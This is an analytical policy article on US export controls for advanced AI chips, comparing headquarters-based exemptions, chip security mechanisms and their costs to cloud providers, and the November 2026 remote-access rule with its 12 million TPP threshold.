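Three months later, BIS rebuilt the program around nationality. It released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 13, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted companies into three tiers to decide which could avoid the requirement.

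- **Tier 1** covered the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan.
- **Tier 2** covered most of the world, including Singapore, Israel and several NATO members.
- **Tier 3** covered Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

A company's tier depended on both its own location and the headquarters of its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain. A Singaporean company's data center in Germany therefore did not qualify as Tier 1.

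The rule split the 2024 authorization in two. Only Tier 1 companies could become universal validated end users, a status that let them build data centers across Tier 2 countries under a single authorization. Tier 2 companies could apply to become national validated end users, but they needed a separate approval for each country and faced quarterly caps on computing power. BIS set those caps to keep the clusters about 12 months, or one chip generation, behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. Applicants also had to satisfy BIS about their ownership, staff, supply chain, physical security and acceptable uses, and were then subject to audits and reporting requirements.

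Companies with Universal status faced limits on where they could put their computing power, which Gibson Dunn calls unprecedented in US export rules. They could put no more than 25% of their total outside Tier 1 countries and no more than 7% in any single Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

An American hyperscaler with computing power equal to a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it would have needed at least four Tier 2 countries to use its full allowance there.

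Companies without validated status faced much lower limits. BIS would presume approval of license applications for a Tier 2 country only up to a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. At about 15,800 TPP per chip, that is roughly 50,000 H100s for the whole country, fewer than our hypothetical hyperscaler alone could have installed there. A separate exception let each Tier 2 company receive 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a license.

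The Diffusion Rule favored allied companies as well as American ones. Nebius, which has its headquarters in the Netherlands, could have sought universal status on the same terms as CoreWeave. Unlike CoreWeave, it would not have had to keep half of its computing power in the United States, because that requirement applied only to American companies.

None of this took effect in practice. The main license requirements were due to start on May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes continuing confusion about which parts were still valid.

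BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on November 19, 2026. It also removed the data center validated end user authorization, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That was the only program that had required cloud operators to report their inventories. Preapproval remains for the United Arab Emirates, where shipments need a license unless every party to the transaction is on a preapproved list.

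### Trusted US persons in the GAIN AI and AI Overwatch bills

Congress has twice tried to write its own exemption for American companies. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have given American buyers the chance to buy advanced chips before their makers could sell them to China. It would also have exempted "trusted" US persons, which in export law include companies, from license requirements. The Senate included the act in the defense bill it passed on October 9, 2025, according to Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips*. Negotiators later dropped it from the final package.

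On April 30, 2026, Banks introduced another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its main purpose is to restrict chip sales to China. Eastland reports that it would block chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. But it also exempts trusted US persons. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, describes this exemption as a fast track for American companies exporting to allies.

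The exemption is demanding. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, a company would need:

- strong physical security and cybersecurity
- checks on its customers
- annual audits
- a preference for American suppliers
- no more than 10% ownership by entities based mainly in countries of concern.

The hyperscalers should easily meet the ownership limit. US securities law requires investors to disclose stakes above 5% in a listed company, so a single Chinese holding of 10% would already be public. If Commerce decided to count many small holdings together, the total would be harder to calculate.

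The Overwatch exemption explicitly requires the trusted company to keep both ownership and control of a chip once it is operating, whereas the Chip Security Act requires only control. The difference matters because cloud companies don't always own the chips they run. A neocloud that leases its GPUs from a financing company with legal title could certify them under the Chip Security Act but might not be able to use the Overwatch exemption. Microsoft would neither own nor control chips that belong to Nscale and sit in Nscale's racks.

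It is unclear how much the exemption would help trusted companies. The bill's central license requirement covers exports to countries of concern, according to the heading of the main section in U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act*, but a trusted company couldn't use the exemption for Macau, Hong Kong or any country under a US arms embargo. The exemption would be useful mainly where other BIS rules require a license and the government worries about diversion. In November, BIS returned to requiring licenses for two groups of countries, D:1 and D:4, which include Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says that BIS will presume approval for those countries. A trusted company would probably have got its license anyway, so the exemption would spare it months of waiting and some uncertainty.

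PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act* describes a similar exemption in Representative Brian Mast's House version. The Senate version also provides for extending the exemption to allied countries later, according to the legislation site BillTrack50. That would partly restore the Diffusion Rule's approach, but American companies would have a head start of unknown length.

They could also have a head start on the Chip Security Act. Commerce would have 90 days to write rules for designating trusted companies. If the president signed the defense package on December 20, 2026, and the April deadline survived, those rules would be due by March 20, 2027. The final rule on chip security mechanisms would be due nine months later.

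### The license requirement for five countries

The November 19, 2026 rule is the only one of these measures that now gives American cloud companies a legal advantage. It added a license requirement for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. The requirement does not apply if the ultimate consignee (the final recipient abroad) or the end user is headquartered in the United States or has a US ultimate parent. In return, the exporter must file monthly reports with BIS.

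If Microsoft or CoreWeave orders GPUs for its own data center in Johor, Malaysia, the shipment needs no license under the five-country requirement, and the exporter reports it. Nebius or a Malaysian company would need a license for identical chips there. None of these companies would need a license for chips in Ireland under the geographic rules.

Chip sales by American companies can still need a license if the customer isn't American. Martin interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells servers and has its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. Orders from its Malaysian customers now need licenses. Rudometkin said that honest customers who had already passed background checks faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", though he supported safeguards that weed out bad buyers. He couldn't yet say whether the company would lose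 business because of the rule or only see it slow down.

A&O Shearman describes monthly reporting as the exclusion's only condition, so companies don't have to pass an audit, meet a security standard or promise to keep custody of the chips. The license requirement protects custody indirectly, because it also covers transfers within the five countries. Microsoft, for example, would need a license to sell its Johor servers to a Malaysian company. But to enforce this, BIS would have to find out about the sale, and the law does not require Microsoft to prove each year that it hasn't sold the servers.

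The rules are less clear about partnerships. A local partner that runs Oracle's Alloy service on its own chips is the consignee and, on the ordinary reading, the end user, so it would need a license even though the service carries an American company's name. But if BIS treated a company that rents the whole site as the end user, a Malaysian operator could import chips without a license by signing Microsoft as its tenant. Export law has mostly treated rented computing power as a service rather than possession of the chip, which favors treating the operator as the end user. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to submit public comments asking BIS to settle such questions.

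The exclusion applies only to the five-country requirement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) stresses that it displaces no other export control. American operators still face the new limits on serving Chinese customers remotely, and they need licenses for Saudi Arabia like everyone else. If the Chip Security Act passes, chips that enter Malaysia without a license after the Act's final rule takes effect will still need a security mechanism.

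The Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If the exclusion applied to each new country, every addition would put foreign operators under a license requirement that American ones avoided. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which suggests that policy changes could come from outside BIS, the agency that administers it.

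### Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds

Nvidia made a similar distinction on November 30, eleven days after the rule took effect, when it announced that foreign neoclouds must use Fleet Intelligence. It did not require this of the hyperscalers or American neoclouds.

The requirement does not depend on where a data center is. Nebius would have to run the software at a data center in Finland, even though Finland is an ally and chips going there need no license under the geographic rules. CoreWeave would not have to run it at a site there. BIS at least considered which countries are risky as well as where a company is headquartered.

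Nvidia's requirement is private policy, so the company can change it, waive it for a good customer or extend it to Americans. Complying with it also brings no legal benefit. Rudometkin said his company would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval, but neither Nvidia nor BIS has said it would help.

The requirement could still influence the government's rules. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia will now require tracking software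 at dozens of foreign companies.

That makes it harder to argue that software checks fail the bill's feasibility test. Since Commerce can vary the mechanism by party, it could adopt Nvidia's division largely unchanged, with software checks for foreign neoclouds and certification for American companies.

### Is headquarters a good guide to diversion risk?

The main argument for basing the rules on where a company is headquartered is that US law is easier to enforce against American companies, which have executives, bank accounts and records within reach of US courts. If Amazon lied to BIS about its chips in Singapore, prosecutors could bring charges without the Singaporean government's help, and Amazon would be risking far more than the value of the chips. A foreign neocloud might have no US assets to seize.

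But being based in the US doesn't prevent a company from diverting chips. The co-founder of Super Micro, a California company, faces diversion charges, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, is also under scrutiny. These cases are too few to establish whether American or foreign companies divert more, and BIS hasn't published figures that would.

A smuggler could also exploit a test based on headquarters by setting up a company in the United States to order chips for Malaysia. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the exclusion covers only "certain" American recipients, so BIS may have a way to screen out shell companies. The exporter also still has to ask questions about a suspicious buyer. Even so, the Overwatch bill's audits and ownership limit would be a much bigger obstacle than a monthly report.

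Custody is better evidence because it concerns the chips themselves. When a company's own staff guard, run, repair and destroy its hardware, there are few chances for theft. Those safeguards don't cover chips in transit. Amazon can protect its servers in transit when it ships them to itself, but a neocloud that relies on a distributor for delivery usually can't.

The measures now in force use the location of a company's headquarters as the criterion because it is quick to check. The bills in the defense package would add custody of the chips as a criterion, which is harder to prove but would give foreign companies a possible way to qualify for the same treatment. The table lists each measure as of December 5, 2026.

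| Measure | Who qualifies | What they must prove | What they save | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act: operator certification | July 2025 draft: US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries. June 2026 text: also others the Secretary considers reliable | All covered chips are accounted for, under continuous and secure control | Possibly an on-site audit or technical check of each chip, but no license | In the negotiated defense package, with final wording unreleased |
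| Data center validated end user (October 2024) | Operators that BIS vetted in advance, whether American or not | Security at the site, then inventory logs and two reports a year | A license for each shipment | Removed in November 2026 |
| Universal validated end user (January 2025) | Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allies | Security, plus compliance with the 25% and 7% limits and, for American companies, the 50% minimum at home | Separate approvals for data centers in Tier 2 countries | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |
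| National validated end user (January 2025) | Tier 2 companies, one country at a time | Ownership, security, staffing and acceptable use | A license for each shipment, up to quarterly caps | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |
| GAIN AI Act exemption | "Trusted" US persons | Trusted status | License requirements | Passed the Senate in October 2025; dropped from the final defense bill |
| AI Overwatch Act exemption | "Trusted" US persons, with a possible later extension to allies | Security, customer checks, annual audits, limited ownership from countries of concern, and continued ownership and control of the chips | Some license requirements, but not for embargoed countries, Hong Kong or Macau | In the negotiated defense package, with final wording unreleased |
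| Five-country rule: US-headquartered exclusion | Recipients headquartered in the United States or with a US ultimate parent | Headquarters or parentage, with monthly reports from the exporter | A license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | In force since November 19, 2026; open for comment until January 19, 2027 |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement | American neoclouds and the hyperscalers are outside it | American headquarters, for a neocloud | Mandatory installation of the software | Company policy, announced on November 30, 2026 |

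## Which chip security features would help or hurt a cloud provider?

The Chip Security Act would leave the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department, and that choice matters more to a cloud provider than whether the bill passes. A location check costs little and reveals little, while an operating license that expires unless renewed could stop a whole data center. Tamper evidence, usage metering and workload verification fall in between. The June 2026 text requires none of the three by name, but Commerce could add them after its follow-up study of stronger mechanisms.

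### Location checks

If Commerce asked for chips to send timed replies to landmark servers, the equipment would be the smaller part of the cost. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a critique of the original 2025 bill from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists costs beyond firmware and servers, such as compliance procedures, audits, and coordination between lawyers, engineers and sales staff. Hyperscalers already employ people who do this kind of work to comply with other rules.

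False alarms could take up much of those people's time. CSIS points out that hyperscalers rarely run all their chips at once and that many data centers sit behind firewalls or have no outside connection, so a chip that doesn't respond hasn't necessarily been stolen. A chip that does respond can still fail the check if the network delays its reply. Even the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, and GeoComply, a company that sells location verification, acknowledge this in a February 2026 paper supporting the bill.

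If a company checks a million chips every week and one check in a thousand fails for an innocent reason, there will be 52,000 such failures a year. At half an hour each, investigating them would take 26,000 hours, the work of about 13 full-time employees. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to pay an average of $240,000 a year for each person it hires to carry out the bill. At that rate, the investigations would cost about $3.1 million a year, or $3 per chip. Automatic retries would clear many of the failures, since congestion is temporary. The company could also report which servers it had switched off, but BIS would then be relying on the operator's word again.

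The legal risk is harder to estimate. Under Huizenga's June text, breaking any rule issued under the bill would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction. Location checks also create a record of what a company knew and when. If an engineer dismisses repeated failed checks and the chips are later found in Shenzhen, prosecutors could use that record to show when the company should have noticed the problem.

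Location checks are tolerable for a hyperscaler but seldom its first choice. They would give it some protection against theft, but it rarely loses chips from buildings that its own staff guard. It would get no license relief unless Commerce decided to offer some. If Commerce accepted operator certification instead of location checks, an American hyperscaler could avoid most false alarms.

### Tamper evidence

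Tamper evidence shows whether someone has opened, moved or altered a machine. It can be as simple as a numbered seal on a rack or a switch that records when a server's cover comes off. Signed firmware measurements similarly show whether someone has altered the machine's software.

Seals and switches cost very little next to the servers they protect. Sensors inside the chip would cost far more, because major design changes usually take two to three years, according to CSIS, and designing a leading-edge AI GPU already costs more than $500 million. The June text's clause on hardware changes covers only location verification, so it might not rule out tamper sensors.

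One reported smuggling method makes a good case for tamper detection. The American Security Fund and GeoComply cite a report in The Information that the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek used chips that had passed inspection in data centers in other countries before someone dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. A single inspection would miss this. A broken seal would reveal it at the next visit, and a tamper switch that reported over the network would reveal it the same day.

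Hyperscalers would benefit most at sites where a partner's technicians handle the chips, such as the one Microsoft uses in Norway. In their own buildings, they would mainly face more paperwork for repairs. At the replacement rate the National Center for Supercomputing Applications recorded, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need about 45 swaps a year, and technicians also open servers to fix fans, cables and memory. If Commerce adopts the optional reporting rule, which covers signs of tampering, a technician who forgets to log a repair could trigger a report to BIS.

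### Usage metering

Usage metering records how much computing a chip does over time. Hyperscalers already meter the machines they rent out because they bill by use. Collecting the data would therefore cost them almost nothing, but having to hand it over would hurt them.

In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security proposed that users report processing data to the chip's manufacturer, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the 2025 bill. For most of the GPUs in Google's and Amazon's data centers, that manufacturer is Nvidia, whose chips compete with the ones Google and Amazon design. Nvidia would see from each site's usage figures which customers were short of GPUs and which had too many, just before negotiating their next orders. Even power readings can reveal when a company is training a model. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the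 bill, cites this to argue that companies already collect far more sensitive data than a chip's location.

For the November rule on remote access, a list of which chips each customer can use would be better evidence than metering data. The rule's license requirement starts at 12 million aggregate TPP, a measure of what chips can do at full speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100s. A customer with 1,000 idle H100s would therefore be over the limit while its meter read zero.

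A hyperscaler would therefore give up commercially sensitive data and get little in return. A meter that reported only to the hyperscaler and an independent auditor would remove most of this objection, but it would add little to the hyperscaler's existing billing records.

### Workload verification

A chip's location is weak evidence of who benefits from its use. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve either an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Workload verification would be meant to distinguish between these two cases.

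A provider could check what a customer is running by looking at the customer's code and data, but hyperscalers sell confidential computing to prevent that kind of access. It could instead run the check inside the protected part of the machine and release only the result, but customers would have to trust whoever wrote the check. Or it could rely on outside signs, such as power use and network traffic, which reveal less and lead to more mistakes. For example, a long weather simulation and an AI training run can both keep thousands of GPUs busy for weeks.

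Mistakes by the check would hurt the provider. If it flagged an honest customer, the provider might have to interrupt the customer's work or report it to the government. If it missed a Chinese military contractor, the provider would have a record of having checked and approved the job. Foreign privacy law is another problem, so the June text requires the proposed regulations to explain how they would apply in countries with privacy or data localization laws. It also directs Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops any stronger mechanisms.

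Reliable workload verification could win cloud providers more license relief than a location check, because it addresses remote access as well as theft. A government that could confirm how people were using a cluster would have less reason to refuse the chips. But providers can't count on this relief, since no bill offers it and the technique is unproven at this scale.

### Remote disabling and expiring licenses

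The heaviest proposals would let someone stop a chip from working. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a January 2024 report from the research organization RAND describes two ways to do it:

- **Offline licensing** allows a chip to do a set amount of processing, after which the user must renew its license.
- **A fixed set** limits which other chips, or how many, a chip can communicate with, so that nobody can combine stolen chips into a larger cluster.

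Fixed sets and offline licensing would both interfere with how clouds work. A provider might rent 500 GPUs to one customer this week and combine them with 3,500 others for another customer next week. Under a fixed set, it might need permission each time it regrouped its GPUs or replaced a broken one. Offline licensing would let the provider rearrange its chips freely but require it to renew every license on time.

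Chips that need a current license to run could shut down because someone forgot to renew it. Microsoft Teams went down for several hours in February 2020 because Microsoft had let an authentication certificate expire. If GPUs rent for $3 an hour and 80% of them are in use, a shutdown of 10,000 GPUs would cost the provider $576,000 a day in rent, and a shutdown of a million would cost about $58 million a day, before any refunds to customers. The provider would also depend on whoever issued the licenses, whether Nvidia or the US government, and its foreign customers would know this.

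Even the suspicion that a chip has a backdoor can cause trouble. According to CSIS, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that someone could track or remotely disable the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor.

Disabling chips would offer the best protection against theft, since a thief can't sell a GPU that will stop working. It might also persuade BIS to allow exports to riskier countries. But it would mainly benefit the government and companies with weak custody of their chips. A hyperscaler with good custody already has little trouble with theft, so it would take on the risk of outages for little added protection.

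### Would mandated features make chips less secure?

Critics worry most that a feature built for regulators would also be useful to attackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that Nvidia would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so a flaw in the mechanism could expose the location of chips in military and other sensitive systems. A worse flaw could let an attacker disable them. Older chips might keep the flaw for years after it was fixed in newer ones. According to CSIS, software that "calls home" gives attackers another way in.

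Both critics cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the access feature. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Clipper chip is a poor comparison because it was new hardware for reading private messages, whereas a location check can run as a software update, reads no customer data and can't stop the AI chip from running. The check would use the same authenticated channels Nvidia already uses for remote attestation. Sites with no outside connection could use audits or company certifications instead. The Action Fund also says the bill forbids kill switches, but this overstates the bill, which only avoids requiring them.

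The reply is mostly right about the June 2026 text. Much of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's case concerns kill switches that might have followed from a study in the 2025 bill, and the June text no longer includes that kind of study. The exemption for chips inside the United States helps less, because Nvidia would probably ship the same firmware everywhere, so chips in the United States would contain the code even if nobody used it.

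The critics' claim that smugglers could fool a location check with a virtual private network (VPN) is also weak. A VPN can disguise an internet address, but it adds delay, which makes a chip look farther from a landmark. To make the chip look closer, a smuggler would need another machine near the landmark that could sign replies with the chip's own key. CSIS raises a stronger concern when it asks what happens if someone breaks into the protected part of the chip, because a method for extracting keys might work on every chip of that generation.

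For a cloud company, the most serious remaining risk is a software failure across a whole fleet. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, with no attacker involved. A monitoring program on every GPU server could do similar damage if it ran with enough privileges. Hyperscalers limit this risk by testing updates on a few machines first, and they would want any rule to leave them time to do so.

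The risk also depends on how many companies run the same program. If Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence becomes standard among foreign neoclouds, one bad release could affect many of them at once, while hyperscalers using their own tools would keep running. By contrast, a leak of rough location data would do a hyperscaler little harm, because Microsoft and Amazon already publish the regions where they operate.

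Apart from cost, a hyperscaler has a good reason to prefer operator certification and on-site audits, because they add no new code to the chips.

### A worked example with 10,000 GPUs

TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of about $53,000 for an Nvidia GB200. If that is the price per GPU, an overseas cluster of 10,000 GPUs would cost a cloud company about $530 million.

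The example assumes that a million chips worldwide share the verification network, so this cluster pays 1% of the highest published estimates, $12.5 million a year for servers and $1 million for firmware. It also assumes two full-time employees, at the Congressional Budget Office's figure for BIS staff, and one outside audit. A year of verification then costs:

- $125,000 for landmark servers
- $10,000 for firmware
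- $480,000 for staff
- $100,000 for the audit.

The total is $715,000, and two thirds of it is pay.

Now suppose that the company waits three months for an export license. Three months is 2,190 hours. If the GPUs would have rented for $3 an hour and 80% of them would have been in use, the lost rent is:

10,000 × 2,190 × 0.8 × $3 = $52.6 million

If the company has already borrowed the full price at 10% a year, three months of interest comes to $13.3 million. The rental price, usage and interest rate are all assumptions, and large customers negotiate their own terms.

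Adding the lost rent and the interest together would overstate the company's loss. If the GPUs become obsolete on the same date either way, the company loses three months of rent, but it would have paid the interest anyway. If the delay only moves the whole rental period back by three months, the company eventually collects the rent and loses only the extra interest. The actual loss is probably closer to the lost rent, because an old GPU earns less each year as newer ones arrive.

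The company would save some electricity while it waited, but most of the loss would remain. Nellis and Cherney, in *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips*, report that a rack of 72 GB300s, a close relative of the GB200, uses 142 kilowatts. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs use about 20 megawatts, which would cost $3.5 million over three months at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The table changes the assumptions in several ways. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

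| Case | Year of verification | Rent lost | Or extra interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.7 | 52.6 | 13.3 |
| Weak market: $1.50 an hour, 60% in use, 5% interest | 0.7 | 19.7 | 6.6 |
| Strong market: $5 an hour, 90% in use, 12% interest | 0.7 | 98.6 | 15.9 |
| License takes one month | 0.7 | 17.5 | 4.4 |
| Company has paid only a 20% deposit | 0.7 | 52.6 | 2.7 |
| Amazon Trainium3 chips at $22,500 each, renting for $1.50 an hour | 0.7 | 26.3 | 5.6 |
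| This cluster pays for the entire verification network | 14.1 | 52.6 | 13.3 |

Verification costs more than the delay only in the last row, and only if the company's loss is limited to interest. In the base case, verification would pay for itself if it had at least a 1.4% chance of preventing three months of lost rent. If its only benefit were preventing theft, it would have to prevent the theft of 14 GPUs a year to pay for itself.

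But nobody is offering this trade, because a company that needed a license would still need one after installing the mechanism.

The value of trading verification for lighter licensing would also depend on the provider and the country. In Malaysia, avoiding a three-month wait could save Nebius $52.6 million but would save Microsoft nothing, because of the exclusion for US-headquartered companies. In Saudi Arabia, where the exclusion doesn't apply, both would gain. Foreign neoclouds therefore have the strongest reason to ask for this trade, while American hyperscalers have a reason to keep the current rules in Southeast Asia.

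The mandate could also cause delays. If Commerce required location checks and a supplier's firmware wasn't ready by the deadline, new chips couldn't legally ship. Each quarter of delay would cost the same $52.6 million in lost rent per 10,000 GPUs. A hyperscaler could ask to use operator certification instead, but a neocloud that Commerce didn't consider reliable would have to wait or arrange audits.

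### When the cloud company designs the chip

Google, Amazon and Microsoft design AI chips partly to depend less on Nvidia, and a chip security mandate would give them another reason to do so. Nvidia controls the firmware and signing keys for its chips and may receive the data that its monitoring software collects. A cloud company that designs its own chips can decide what the security mechanism records and who sees the results, as long as the Commerce Department accepts the mechanism.

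The company would have to develop the firmware itself, but it could spread the cost over many chips. Nellis and Cherney report that Microsoft may deploy more than a million of its new Maia 300 chips in 2027. If the firmware cost $1 million, as in the estimates for Nvidia, that would be about $1 per chip. This estimate applies only if the chip already has a secure signing key. Adding one to a finished design would take much longer.

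These advantages are clearest while the company keeps its chips in its own data centers. The three companies have moved away from that at different speeds.

**Google** has gone furthest with its tensor processing units (TPUs). It first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026 but still keeps most TPUs for itself, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by October, sales of TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth.

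Google is also seeking deals with neoclouds. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Google, yapay zeka çiplerini ilk kez dış müşterilere açıyor* cites a report in The Information that Google had reached a deal with Fluidstack, a London-based neocloud, and was in talks with CoreWeave and Crusoe. Google gave Fluidstack a $3.2 billion financial guarantee and bought about 14% of the company. Meta also runs TPUs in production, but Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* says, despite its headline, that it is unclear where those chips are.

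**Amazon** will start shipping its Trainium chips to customers' data centers in late 2027, at first as ready-to-use systems, TechSpot reports. For now, customers rent the chips from Amazon. Its engineers are already testing them in buildings Amazon didn't design.

**Microsoft** mostly uses its Maia chips to run its own AI services and OpenAI's models. In May 2026, Mint's *Anthropic in talks to use Microsoft's custom AI chip* reported that Azure customers couldn't yet rent them. Microsoft has discussed supplying the chips to Anthropic, but the two hadn't completed a deal by October, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Chip* (2026).

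Oracle relies on AI chips from other companies, so it doesn't face these choices.

A hyperscaler gives up custody when it sells a chip to a customer who will run it elsewhere. Amazon might certify every Trainium chip in its own Frankfurt data center, because its staff run, repair and destroy them. If it sells the same chips to a German bank, it can't honestly promise continuous control. The bank would need to qualify for certification itself, admit auditors, or use a location check. A location check would require Amazon's firmware and keys, and probably a service run by Amazon to verify the replies.

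Owning part of the customer wouldn't necessarily solve this. Google's 14% stake in Fluidstack does not make it a Google subsidiary, so if Fluidstack installed TPUs outside the United States, it would have to persuade Commerce that it was reliable or use another mechanism.

The June text would apply to chip designers even if they never sold a chip, but selling chips would make BIS's requests for information harder to answer. Google could use its inventory to answer questions about chips in its own data centers, but for chips it had sold, it would need contracts requiring customers to keep records, answer questions and report when they moved or resold the hardware. It would also need to investigate buyers before shipping, as sellers of controlled goods already must.

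Nvidia's experience shows how far these duties can grow. Tom's Hardware reports that an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under scrutiny for possible diversion. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had counted all its GPUs there. Even so, senators questioned him about export compliance at a televised hearing on December 3, 2026, according to Eastland. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia is expanding its compliance work with inspections after delivery and a chief compliance officer who will report to Huang. Google and Amazon would need a similar compliance program if they sold chips abroad in large numbers.

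Selling chips would also give cloud providers some of Nvidia's power over customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia now requires cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enroll in Fleet Intelligence to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to its GPUs. Google could offer TPU buyers a similar deal and would then learn how they used its chips. Google might not want Nvidia to learn the same about its own use of GPUs.

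A strict mandate would make renting chips abroad more attractive than selling them, because a company that rents out chips keeps the evidence it needs, while a seller has to get it from the buyer. A hyperscaler could try to avoid this problem by installing its own systems, with its own technicians, in a customer's building. That may not satisfy the customers Amazon has in mind. In June 2026, Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip business, cited growing demand outside the United States for locally controlled computing power, according to the Russian site ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026). Those buyers want control themselves, so Amazon would have to give it up when its sales begin in late 2027. Commerce's final rule would also be due then if the bill becomes law this month.

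## What would cloud providers lose if regulators checked their customers as well as their chips?

The mechanisms in the Chip Security Act can show where a chip is or who has custody of it, but not who is renting it. Since November 19, 2026, a separate BIS rule has also made data center operators responsible for who rents their chips. The rule covers American cloud providers and, unlike a location check, can make them lose customers.

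### Why a chip's location doesn't identify its user

In March 2026, ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was preparing to use 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips located outside China. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Aolani Cloud would own and run the $2.5 billion cluster in Malaysia. Nvidia did not object and said such a cluster was legal if its builders had complied with export controls.

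This cluster would pass a location check. The chips would respond to a landmark server in Malaysia within a few milliseconds, an auditor would find them in their racks, and Aolani could truthfully say that it had never lost custody. But ByteDance's engineers would still be able to use the chips' computing power over the internet.

BIS left room for such rentals because it wrote its controls for shipments. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had advised companies that selling computing capacity wasn't subject to export rules, since the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened controls on sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

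### The 12 million TPP threshold

The new control in the export regulations (15 C.F.R. 744.24) requires a license to export, reexport or transfer an advanced AI chip if the sender knows the chip is going to a data center that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable.

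The H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758.3 chips

A data center could therefore give restricted companies access to 758 H100s, and the 759th would require a license. National Law Review uses a slightly higher TPP of 15,832, which puts the 758th chip just over the line. Its estimates for newer hardware show how little equipment it takes:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
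|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The Malaysian cluster would exceed the threshold 108 times over. A much smaller customer renting 758 H100s would pay about $18.6 million a year at $2.80 an hour, SemiAnalysis's August price for a one-year contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. A Chinese customer of that size would matter a great deal to a small neocloud but very little to Microsoft.

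A provider can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's chips across several sites, because the rule adds up access across "linked data centers", whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. Hyperscalers build their cloud regions this way so that one building can take over when another fails.

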